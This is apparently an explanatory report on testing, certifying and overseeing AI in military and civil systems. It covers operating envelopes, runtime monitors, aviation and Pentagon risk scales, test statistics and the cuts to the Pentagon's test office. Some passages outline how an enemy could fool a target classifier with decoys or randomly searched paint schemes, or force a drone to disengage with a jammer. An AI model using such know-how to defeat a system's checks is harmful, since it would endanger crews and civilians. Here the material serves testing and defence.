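- **Secrecy.** The customer might not tell the developer all the details of the mission. The developer may then write an incomplete or incorrect domain, collect the wrong data and verify the model against the wrong requirements.
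- **Scarce data.** Secrecy also limits the real pictures available, so the developer can't easily check whether the datasets represent the real conditions.
- **The enemy.** Decoys and infrared jammers change what the model receives, and conditions in a military operation change quickly enough to leave the model out of date.

The engineers suggest involving the customer in training the model, using synthetic data, training and testing with adversarial examples, and updating the model more often. Involving the customer directly addresses secrecy. Synthetic data helps less than it might seem, because whoever programs the simulator also needs to know the real conditions.

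### Can an envelope stay fixed in a war?

The Airbus study and the Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems supply the materials for a stronger argument, namely that a fixed envelope is impossible in war. Neither states it in this form, but it would run as follows:

1. A test is evidence only about conditions similar to those tested.
2. To fix an envelope that will hold throughout a war, developers would have to know the war's conditions when they write the requirements. The Department of Defense describes full prior knowledge of the scenarios an autonomous system will face as "effectively impossible".
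3. Testers can't avoid the problem by testing everything. The guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, threats and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of different conditions.
4. The enemy changes the conditions on purpose, and has most reason to choose those in which the system fails.
5. Friendly forces change the mission too. The GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, was designed for fixed targets such as buildings, but crews worked out how to use it against moving vehicles.
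6. The system will therefore meet conditions outside any envelope that its developers fixed in advance, so a fixed envelope is impossible.

The first five premises are largely right, but they establish only that a system will sometimes leave its envelope, not that nobody can write one. An envelope describes the conditions in which a system has been shown to work, so its writers don't need to predict where people will use it. Valot and colleagues did not need to know which takeoffs a helicopter would make. They needed ranges for 14 measurements and a way to notice when a helicopter was outside them. Similarly, a drone classifier's envelope could include desert and exclude snow, and it would remain true and useful if the war moved north.

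The second and third premises also apply to civilian life. FEMA, the US disaster agency, used a model to assess damage to buildings from aerial pictures. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, records that FEMA officials expected accuracy problems when the pictures came from regions unlike those in the training data. They had also found that the model had difficulty distinguishing between types of dwelling. Neither problem involved an enemy. A disaster agency can't choose where the next hurricane will strike, and houses differ from one region to another.

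The FEMA evidence is limited because GAO reports what officials expected in new regions and gives no measured drop in accuracy. The officials also had not documented what they told the vendor about these problems, so other FEMA staff using the same contract might not have learned of them. FEMA had retired the system by February 2026, but GAO does not say why. The X-ray models that did worse at other hospitals are better evidence of the same effect because researchers measured the drop. EASA also expects the conditions around an approved aviation model to change over time, and its concept paper calls for methods to detect these changes.

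Some military systems, however, have narrow and fairly stable operating envelopes. The refueling model has to recognize two types of friendly aircraft, whose pilots want the tanker to see them. Its operating domain is arguably easier to specify than that of a civilian car in a busy city. The Pentagon's guidebook also describes task-based certification, under which an autonomous system receives approval for specific tasks in limited operations, then for more tasks as it performs well. The system's envelope stays fixed until its approval is expanded.

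The fourth premise is the hardest to answer. Instruments can measure altitude and visibility, so a system can detect when either is out of range. No instrument measures whether a truck is a plywood decoy, and the classifier cannot warn of a decoy it fails to recognize. An envelope can list the decoys that testers tried, but neither the system nor its crew may know when the enemy has introduced a new one. This problem arises wherever someone is trying to deceive the system, so it affects a target classifier much more than a refueling camera.

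### When a system leaves its envelope

The mildest response is to reject the model's output. If the helicopter's weight estimate is marked invalid, the aircraft could go back to the pessimistic calculation that operators use now, though it would lose some efficiency. This works only where there is an older method and enough time to use it.

A second response is to hand the task to a person. EASA's concept paper covers AI that assists people or works with them, and in both cases the person can oversee and override the system. During refueling, the operator on the tanker might guide the boom by hand if the camera system lost the receiving aircraft. But the operator has to notice the problem, which is less likely if the warning system gives too many false alarms.

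Suppose a system spends 20 of every 1,000 hours outside its operating envelope. Its monitor detects 95 percent of those hours and wrongly raises an alarm in 3 percent of the others. The monitor will flag 19 hours correctly (0.95 × 20) and about 29 wrongly (0.03 × 980). About 60 percent of the alarms will be false, even though the monitor seems accurate, and operators may learn to ignore them. Narrowing the envelope could make this worse by producing more alarms in conditions that the model handles well.

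The third response is a safe mode, which the monitor in a runtime assurance system can trigger automatically. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists responses ranging from an alert to a recovery maneuver or a controlled shutdown. It also warns that defining the boundary of safe behavior, and checking it continuously while the system runs, is a significant challenge when many conditions interact. The monitor also uses computing power.

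Under the U.S. Department of Defense's test manual, testers also support systems that automatically disengage the AI when its performance becomes a problem. Stopping is often the safe choice for a civilian machine on the ground, but it can make a military mission fail, and an enemy can exploit that. If a drone flies home whenever its infrared sensor receives strange inputs, an enemy can send it home with a jammer instead of having to fool the classifier. Testers therefore need to measure how easily an opponent can force a system to disengage, as well as whether it disengages when it should.

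The last possibility is to keep using the system and accept the risk. Civilian operators have less freedom to do this, because the maker's evidence and the approval apply to the declared conditions. Accepting the risk is common in the armed forces. According to the guidebook, troops have often adapted equipment to unexpected problems regardless of its original purpose. The guidebook warns commanders against both using an autonomous system in a new situation where it doesn't work and failing to use it where it would work.

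A commander whose drones were tested only over desert may have to decide whether to use them in snow. The classifier's desert score is little help, but a test that included some snow could show that it still finds half the trucks and seldom reports one that isn't there. The commander might then use it to suggest places for the crew to search, but not take an empty screen as proof that the road is clear. If the test showed that the classifier missed half the trucks and also made frequent false reports, switching it off could be better.

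Commanders have less discretion over where to use an autonomous weapon, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive can require new approvals for a new operating environment. A change of place can matter as much as a change of software. In the Pentagon's example, a vehicle built for marked American roads is later needed in Britain, where it would have to drive on the other side of the road even if its code were unchanged.

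## How much failure each side accepts

A commander who sends desert-tested drones over snow accepts a risk that nobody has measured. When engineers can estimate a risk, civil aviation and the Pentagon both rate it by the severity and probability of the failure. In civil aviation, some combinations of the two rule out approval, while at the Pentagon the combination determines which official has to accept the risk.

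### The civil aviation scale

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aircraft in the United States. Its *AC 25.1309-1B* explains how airliner makers can show that their systems are safe enough. It accompanies a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that standardized these safety assessments. Engineers sort each failure condition, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, into one of five classes by its effects.

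| Class | Typical effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience for passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
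| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

The probability is an average over the working lives of all airplanes of one type. If 1,000 airliners each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours, and a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would happen 0.06 times on average. The FAA therefore describes a catastrophic failure as acceptable only if it is not expected to occur in the life of the whole fleet.

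For the two rarest classes of failure, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit, and it asks for no calculation for minor failures. But no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability, and a calculation alone is generally insufficient to show that a catastrophic condition is rare enough, because both the data and the methods are uncertain.

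The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Regulators started with about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which roughly a tenth were due to the airplane's systems. They therefore aimed for no more than one per 10 million hours for all systems combined. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, which left a limit of one per billion hours for each.

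### The Pentagon's matrix

The Pentagon's equivalent is the standard MIL-STD-882. A catalog entry for the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists edition E, with a change from September 2023, as the current version. The tables date from the edition's original text, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). The 2023 change apparently didn't alter the tables, since *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), a defense industry conference presentation, doesn't include them among the amendments it describes. In 2024 the Pentagon was considering a new edition after reviewers found 62 gaps in edition E, according to slides from a National Defense Industrial Association conference.

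The standard covers mishaps, which are events that unintentionally cause death, injury, damage or environmental harm. A mishap is catastrophic if it could kill someone, leave someone permanently and totally disabled, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in the hospital, or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps could cause lost workdays or cost at least $100,000, and negligible ones fall below both thresholds. Engineers combine a mishap's severity with its probability to find the risk level.

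| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

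Most of these numbers are examples from an optional appendix. The mandatory text says only that "improbable" generally means less than one in a million, and each program has to document the numbers it uses.

Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an official must accept a known risk before a program exposes people or equipment to it. The program manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, one level up, and high risks go to the acquisition executive of the service or of the whole Pentagon. A representative of the system's users must also agree to accept serious and high risks.

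Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a jammed control surface sends a drone into its ground crew. The mishap is classed as catastrophic because it could kill someone. At that probability the risk is serious, so the decision to accept it falls to the program executive officer. If a backup actuator reduced the probability to less than one in a million, the risk would be medium and the program manager could accept it. Under the standard, engineers should first try to remove the hazard or change the design, and rely on warnings and training only when better measures aren't feasible.

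An official with enough authority can accept any risk in the matrix, even one that is both frequent and catastrophic, though the decision leaves a written record. The FAA can't approve an airliner with such a risk without a formal exemption.

The Pentagon's limit of one in a million can be laxer or stricter than the FAA's one in a billion per flight hour, depending on whether the program counts flight hours, missile firings, miles or the life of one item. If it counts flight hours, the Pentagon's limit is a thousand times laxer. But for a drone that flies 5,000 hours in its life, one in a million per lifetime is one in 5 billion per hour, which is stricter than the FAA's limit. The two agencies also define "catastrophic" differently. The Pentagon uses it for a single death or the crash of an unoccupied $12 million drone, while the FAA would class the death of one passenger as "hazardous".

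For software, the Pentagon's standard uses the software's degree of control instead of its probability of failure, because the chance that one software function will fail is hard to determine and can't be estimated from historical data. Acquisition programs rate software from 1, when it controls dangerous hardware and nobody could safely intervene, to 5, when it has no effect on safety. This rating and the severity of the possible accident determine how much work the software needs. Software that could cause a death by acting autonomously needs an analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth safety testing. If any of this is skipped, the program must record a high risk, and its manager must either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

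### What a test can prove

Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion by flying. The runway finder's formula also works for flight hours, where *p* is the chance of a failure in each hour and *n* is the number of hours. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes the chance of no failures 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. Getting the bound down to one in a billion requires about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of flying for one airplane, or 340 years for 1,000 airplanes. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

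Engineers can test hardware parts separately. Showing that a part fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 parts on test benches can accumulate in about four months. If two such parts fail independently, both will fail in the same hour less than once in 10 billion hours. This calculation doesn't apply to two copies of the same program, because they contain the same mistakes.

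Civil aviation therefore relies on development assurance, which checks requirements, design and implementation for errors, much as learning assurance checks the learning process. Assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions whose failure would not affect safety. DO-178C, the usual standard for aviation software, has 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E.

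Meeting all 71 objectives is good evidence that the developers worked carefully, but it doesn't prove a failure rate of one in a billion. Engineers still have to judge whether careful work makes catastrophic errors rare enough. The safety record of earlier airliners supports the judgment that it does for conventional software. The learning assurance process for trained models has no comparable record yet.

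A military test of mission success can often require a much lower success rate. Suppose the air force wants a drone that finds its assigned convoy on at least 95 percent of flights. A drone with a success rate of exactly 95 percent would have a 0.95^45 = 9.9 percent chance of succeeding in all of 45 trials, and a worse drone would have a smaller chance. So that result would show, with 90 percent confidence, that the success rate is at least 95 percent. Testers could fly 45 trials in a few weeks. If the drone fails once, they need 77 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. To show a success rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence, they need 230 trials without a failure.

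Such a short test often rejects good systems. A drone that succeeds 97 percent of the time is better than the air force asked for, but it has only about a one in four chance of completing 45 trials without a failure. Testers who want to give it a fair chance of passing need a longer test that allows some failures.

The 5 percent covers flights that don't find the convoy, while the one in a billion covers fatal crashes, so these figures don't show that armed forces tolerate 50 million times as much failure as airlines. The Pentagon's matrix would rate a 5 percent chance of killing the drone's ground crew as a high risk. Airlines also accept many failures that only cause delays.

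### Why neither bound survives an enemy

Both calculations assume that inputs are sampled at random, which is false when an enemy chooses them. A test without failures shows that the pictures on which a classifier fails are rare among pictures chosen the way the testers chose theirs, but an enemy chooses those pictures on purpose. Even three billion hours of testing without a failure would make no difference unless there were no such pictures at all, and random testing can't show that.

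The same arithmetic helps the attacker. If one paint scheme in 100,000 fools the classifier, an enemy who tries schemes at random on a captured copy has a 95 percent chance of finding one that works within about 300,000 attempts. At 30 simulated pictures a second, that many attempts take less than three hours.

Testers can ask specialists to attack the classifier, but even with a clear threat model, 45 failed attacks are poor evidence that the next one will fail, because attackers learn from each attempt. The severity scales don't help here, because the FAA excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts from the external events in its safety assessments, and the Pentagon's standard counts only unintentional harm as a mishap.

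### A target classifier with "no safety effect"

De Cacqueray and colleagues rated both of their hypothetical military systems on the civil scale. The camera system for aerial refueling received level D, which means its failures should have no worse than minor effects. The target classifier received the lower level E. A model that helps a tanker find a friendly fighter would therefore need more safety evidence than one that identifies tanks and missile launchers for a drone operator.

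The ratings make sense if they are based only on what a malfunction does to the aircraft and the people in or near it. In refueling, a wrong position can reduce the safety margin between the two aircraft. A wrong label leaves the drone flying normally, and its operator still makes the decision.

But having a human operator isn't enough to justify level E. Pilots also make the decisions in an airliner, yet the FAA's guidance on cockpit displays classifies misleading attitude information on both pilots' main displays as catastrophic, because the pilots may believe it and lose control. By the same reasoning, the target classifier's rating should depend on whether the operator would notice a wrong label in time. The Airbus engineers didn't examine this because they left human factors out of their study.

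Level E does not account for people who could die because of a wrong label. Callahan gives the example of a convoy of commercial pickup trucks of a model that both civilians and irregular fighters use in the area. If the classifier labels 20 civilian trucks as military in a month and the operator catches 90 percent of these errors, two civilian trucks remain on the list of possible targets. "No safety effect" would be accurate only if the operator, or someone later in the process, caught every error that mattered. If the classifier instead misses a missile launcher, the air force's own troops or its allies may die.

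Under the Pentagon's standard, how much analysis and testing the classifier needed would depend on how officials described it. Software that gives an operator safety-related information, but doesn't require the operator to act to avoid a mishap, belongs in control category 4. If a death could result, the program has to analyze the software's requirements and architecture and test its safety in depth. Software in category 5 needs none of this. But officials would first have to decide whether a mistaken strike is a mishap. A crew that fires on a truck it wrongly believes to be military intends the strike but not the death of a civilian, and the standard's definition of a mishap doesn't clearly cover that case.

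According to Hales, the 2023 change to the standard added a definition of civilian harm and included requirements for reducing that harm among those a program might have to identify. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, add that programs must pass such requirements on to subcontractors. The change came from a plan that called for features such as the ability to abort a weapon's attack after launch. But the change did not add civilian harm to the severity table, so a program could apparently comply without rating the consequences of a wrong label. The Pentagon's definition also covers wider effects on civilian life, such as damage to essential services, but only "to the extent practicable", a qualification the Stimson Center criticizes as malleable.

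The Airbus rating is defensible because assurance levels are meant to keep aircraft safe, and armed forces have other ways to control what they attack, including legal reviews, rules of engagement and operational tests. The engineers also recommend the full learning assurance process for the classifier despite its level E rating, because the mission depends on the classifier. But a program short of money could ignore that recommendation and treat level E as permission to skip the work. To prevent this, the air force could set a separate limit on false identifications and name the official who may accept a breach of it.

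### Does the cost of delay justify more failure?

Soldiers sometimes have good reason to accept a system that a civil regulator would reject, because people also die while waiting for a better one. In 2007 roadside bombs were killing many American troops in Iraq, and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates made mine-resistant vehicles the Pentagon's top acquisition priority. The Pentagon bought thousands of them while testing continued. The vehicles protected their crews well against bombs, but they were tall and heavy, and some soldiers died in rollovers.

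Suppose a drone system saves *b* lives a month by finding ambushes, and its failures kill *h* people a month. Another *m* months of testing would reduce those deaths to *h*′ a month, and the system would then serve for *T* months. Compared with fielding the system immediately and leaving it unchanged, waiting would lose *m*(*b* − *h*) lives during testing and save *T*(*h* − *h*′) afterward.

Suppose drones save four lives a month, their failures kill one person a month, and six months of testing would halve the deaths from failures. Delaying the drones for testing would lose a net 6 × (4 − 1) = 18 lives. Testing would then save an extra half a life a month, so the delay is worthwhile only if the drones stay in use for more than 36 months afterwards. In a short war, the army should use the drones now. It might do even better to keep testing them while they are in use, provided that it corrects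 the faults.

The argument's weakness is that nobody knows *b* or *h* without some testing, and the people who want the system soonest are likely to overestimate its benefits. If crews stop watching the road because they trust the classifier, the true benefit could be close to zero. The argument is therefore a much stronger case for shortening the test than for skipping it.

A more serious objection is that the calculation adds up deaths regardless of who dies. The mine-resistant vehicles endangered the same soldiers they protected, but a target classifier may protect soldiers while endangering civilians. Other weapons have endangered allies. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries deployed to defend against missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aviators. The Pentagon's procedure for accepting risk has the same imbalance, because a representative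 of the users must agree to serious and high risks, but no one represents civilians or allied pilots.

Supporters of faster fielding can reply that delay also harms civilians. Tired crews watching poor video already misidentify vehicles, and a classifier that makes fewer mistakes would protect civilians. The law of armed conflict doesn't require perfect identification either. The reply is good if someone has compared the classifier with human crews on the same video and counted false identifications separately from missed targets.

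The comparison also has to include the number of strikes. If crews make 10 strikes a day and 4 percent hit the wrong target, they average 0.4 wrong strikes a day. A classifier that halves the error rate but lets crews make 50 strikes a day raises that average to one. The harm from delay is therefore a better reason to accept missed targets than false ones, because missed targets mainly hurt the force that chose to hurry.

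### The human driver as a baseline

Regulators of automated vehicles face a similar choice, because delaying a safer car leaves more of the driving to people. Many use human drivers as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and a draft UN regulation sent to governments in 2026 uses a similar comparison. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

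The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles let manufacturers propose their own criteria but suggest one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on existing accident data. This rate is 100 times the airliner limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, but it matches the original aviation target for all of an airplane's systems combined. An airliner crash, however, can kill hundreds of people.

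Testers can realistically measure automated cars against the death rate of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers, a distance that a large fleet can cover.

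Injuries are more common than deaths, so useful evidence about them arrives sooner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a study by the driverless taxi company Waymo, compares the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver with human driving in the same places and on similar roads. The taxis had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent) and were not significantly worse in any of 11 types of crash. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but the crash reports came from a federal database. The distance was about a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, too short to settle whether the taxis cause fewer deaths.

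A good average doesn't show how a car should have behaved in a particular case. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the taxi had braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. The federal road safety agency opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly, so how the taxi compares with one depends on whether the comparison starts when the child appears or when the car reaches the school.

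Armed forces could judge a target classifier against a human baseline, but they would have to measure that baseline first. Police and insurers record road crashes, while no comparable public record exists of how often drone crews mislabel civilian vehicles. A test team could give experienced crews and the classifier the same videos and the same time to decide, then test the crews again with the classifier's help. The videos would need some decoys built to fool people and others built to fool the classifier, because the enemy will use whichever works.

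## Who runs the tests and what a bad result can stop

Comparing a target classifier with human crews is useful only if someone has to act on the result. American military testers can examine a system more closely than a European notified body, but they have less power to stop it.

| Tester | Independence | Access | What outsiders see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Separate from the officials who buy weapons, but the president can dismiss the director | All Pentagon records and data that the director considers necessary | An unclassified annual report to Congress | Operational testing of a major program, and full production until the director has reported |
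| The services' test agencies | Separate from developers and users, but part of the service that wants the system | The system itself, plus whatever the contract provides | Little, unless the director reports it | Full production of a major weapon until initial operational testing is complete |
| Notified bodies | Independent of the provider, which chooses and pays them | The technical file and data, and the model's parameters if other checks fall short | The certificate, but not the evidence | The sale of a product that needs their certificate |
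| Providers assessing themselves | None | Everything | A declaration of conformity and usually an entry in a register | Only their own sale |

### What the law lets each one stop

Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, operational testing of a major program can't begin until the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation approves the test plan and its funding in writing. After the tests, the director reports whether they were adequate and whether they confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. Until the Secretary of Defense and Congress's defense committees have this report, the Pentagon can't move the program beyond low-rate initial production, a small early run that traditionally supplies the test units.

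The Pentagon can buy a system even if the director's report on it is unfavorable. It could order a thousand drones the day after the director concluded that their classifier missed half the trucks in snow. The director's influence comes mainly from Congress, which gets the same report as the Secretary and could respond to a damaging one by cutting the program's money. The Secretary can attach comments to the report but can't change it.

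The Pentagon can also put a system into operational use before the director reports on it, but the director must then report as soon as practicable. If the early production run yields 50 drones and the air force needs only 50 for the war it is fighting, blocking full production does not stop it from using all the drones it needs.

These rules cover major programs and any others that the director designates. A new classifier for a drone the air force already owns might well be too small to count as a major program, in which case the director would have to designate it to gain any power over it.

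The U.S. Code also requires live fire testing of many weapons before full production. The Secretary can waive the tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and the president can suspend the requirement in wartime. The statute defines survivability testing in terms of firing munitions at a system, but the rule that testers must also attack an AI model and its data comes from the Pentagon's own manual, so the Pentagon could presumably drop it without asking Congress.

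The law protects the director better from the officials who buy weapons than from political leaders. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, and can dismiss the director but must tell Congress why. These terms are in section 139, which PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces with its 2025 amendments. The director can go straight to the Secretary without anyone's approval and can send observers to any operational test. But the director has a right to see only records held in the Pentagon. If a model's parameters are on a company's own computers, the director's access to them depends on the contract.

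A company can't run the operational test of its own major weapon. Its employees may take part only in work they would also do when the system is in combat, such as maintenance. This exception could be large for AI if the company's engineers will retrain the model in the field. An assessment based only on simulation doesn't meet the law's requirement for an operational test.

The services' own test agencies conduct the operational tests. The National Academies trace these agencies to the early 1970s, when the Pentagon told each service to designate a field command that was independent of developers and users and reported directly to the service's chief. A program manager therefore can't order the testers to soften their findings, but the chief who receives the findings may badly want the weapon. The program also pays for the tests, so its manager has a reason to prefer small ones. If a purchase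 is too small for the statute to apply, the official in charge can proceed despite a bad report.

If a notified body refuses to certify a face recognition system that needs a certificate, the provider can't legally sell the system in the EU. The body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate later if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't correct it in time. The provider can appeal. Because providers choose and pay their assessors, a body with a reputation for refusing might lose customers. These powers cover few systems, since most high-risk uses in Annex III go through internal control.

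When a provider assesses itself, a bad result stops the sale only if the provider accepts that it is bad. Suppose the substation classifier detects 98 percent of people when the provider had planned on 99.5. The provider can retrain the classifier, or it can revise the threshold, test again and argue that 98 percent is appropriate. A market surveillance authority might disagree and order a recall, but by then the classifier could have been in use for years.

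In Europe, too, an authority can allow a high-risk system to be used for a limited time before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The director needs staff to use these powers, but the statute calls only for "sufficient professional staff" and gives no number. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 27 May 2025, limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, put its senior executives on leave and ended its contractor support within seven days.

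The office had 126 authorized civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the number of posts had partly recovered, to 45, according to the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The air warfare team, which would presumably oversee a reconnaissance drone, went from 14 posts to 4, then back up to 6. According to Military Times (2026), the office also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which may matter more for AI.

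Hegseth gave two reasons for the cuts in his order. An internal review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law, and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The cuts would also save more than $300 million a year. In a November 2025 speech at the National War College, he extended the argument about delay to the whole department: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

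GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) gives an average of about 12 years for 79 major Pentagon programs to deliver their first usable capability. Programs frequently blame their delays on problems found in testing, but GAO concluded that tests often expose trouble that began with unrealistic plans. It recommended involving testers earlier, which is harder when there are fewer testers.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, replied that the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts or the claimed saving. In a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025), they valued the programs that the office had stopped overseeing at $74.5 billion or more. If weaker oversight let through faults that added 1 percent to that cost, the loss would be $745 million, or about two and a half years of the claimed saving. Even a small effect could therefore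 cancel the saving, though nobody knows how much loss the office's work prevents, and the two lawmakers haven't published the data behind their figure. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will cost far more than the Pentagon saves.

Some of the harm is already visible. GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more programs, including some in fields they didn't know, and had trouble getting test data for about two months because a contractor's work had stopped. Staff also told GAO that weapons with undocumented faults were now more likely to reach troops. They have an interest in saying so, and Military Times points out that this is a risk, not a confirmed case. But a case would be hard to confirm if the people who document faults have left.

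The office also oversees fewer programs, but published counts differ. GAO's table lists 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in fiscal year 2025, a drop of 92. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the office removed programs from its list, which conflicts with GAO's table. The other common figure, 251, comes from the Pentagon, which gave it to Warren on 5 August 2025. Two days later the office posted a list with 94 fewer programs, which would leave 157, not 173. The office may have added programs later, or the counts may follow different rules.

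The staff cuts don't explain every removal. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. But the programs it dropped included the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which the Army was trying to speed up before testing was complete.

Oversight is most limited in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track procedure that skips many usual steps. In February 2026 the office covered 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to cover more. Staff fear that the services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live fire tests. The services' own agencies may still test the others, but without the director checking their work. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programs.

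The office's annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to a letter of 12 August from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Later that month Defense News reported that readers now needed a Pentagon access card. An official said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That worry is reasonable for new reports, but the old ones had been public for years, so any serious adversary has presumably already copied them.

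Warren and Norcross called the removal an apparent attempt to avoid disclosure and argued that Congress had always intended the reports to be public. The statute requires an unclassified version for Congress but doesn't mention a website, so their case is stronger on Congress's intentions than on the law's wording.

Congress has resisted the cuts. Its 2025 amendments require the Secretary to request enough money for the office and allow the director to hire federally funded research centers. But they also require the director to make sure that testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system, and a program manager could cite that requirement to oppose a demanding test plan. Congress also asked for a report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of passing a 2026 spending law, but the Pentagon had not sent it by May.

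### Testing before the purchase

Less than two months before Hegseth's order, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, which covers AI purchases across the federal government. As GAO describes it, agencies should test a proposed system before they award the contract and should be able to monitor and evaluate it regularly afterward. For independent evaluations, they should use data that they have defined themselves, that the vendor can't see, and that are as similar as possible to what the system will receive in use.

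Suppose a federal agency wants the fence classifier for its own buildings. It could film its fences for a few months, label the pictures, keep them from the vendors and run each vendor's product on them. It would need plenty of pictures. If one classifier finds 92 percent of intruders in 500 pictures and another finds 90 percent in a different 500, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.90 × 0.10/500) ≈ 0.018,

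or 1.8 percentage points. That is nearly as large as the difference itself, so the two products might be equally good. With 5,000 pictures each, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and a difference of 2 points would be convincing.

This is close to the Pentagon's independent test dataset, but Pentagon testers have to include examples unlike the training data, while under the memo, test data are meant to resemble normal use. For example, an agency that filmed its fences from May to September would have no snow in its test. The memo's language on testing is also weaker. GAO lists testing before the award among the things agencies are "encouraged" to do, while contract terms on data and intellectual property are among those they "should" include.

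The resemblance suggests that an organization's choice of method depends less on whether it is military than on whether it is buying or selling. The Pentagon and a civilian agency can both test a product for their own purpose, using data from their own cameras. The AI Act regulates sellers, who can't know the conditions at every customer's site. A European airport could also keep a secret test set if it had the staff to build one.

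### Thirteen purchases

For an April 2026 study of how agencies had been buying AI, GAO examined 13 acquisitions: four each at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and two at the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies. GAO analyzed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved.

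The auditors chose cases that varied in kind of AI, type of contract, stage of purchase and effect on the public, among other things. They found most of the civilian cases through public inventories and news reports, and chose the Pentagon's from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities after consulting officials. The sample can therefore show how purchases go wrong, but not how often. It also can't show whether new contracts follow M-25-22, because agencies awarded all 44 before the memo came out.

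Maven, a Pentagon system that finds possible targets in images for people to assess, is the closest of the 13 to the drone classifier. To get it quickly, the Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements, so officials later found they couldn't hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts. They have also given several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. Maven dates from 2017, seven years before the Pentagon's AI test manual, so its early contracts are better evidence that the rules were needed than that anyone broke them.

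When FEMA bought generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage, it couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the system. Awarding a new contract would have made FEMA miss key deadlines, so it used an existing one, which limited the AI terms it could add. FEMA could presumably have run its own tests, but it might have had no way to make the vendor fix any problems. By February 2026, it had retired the system.

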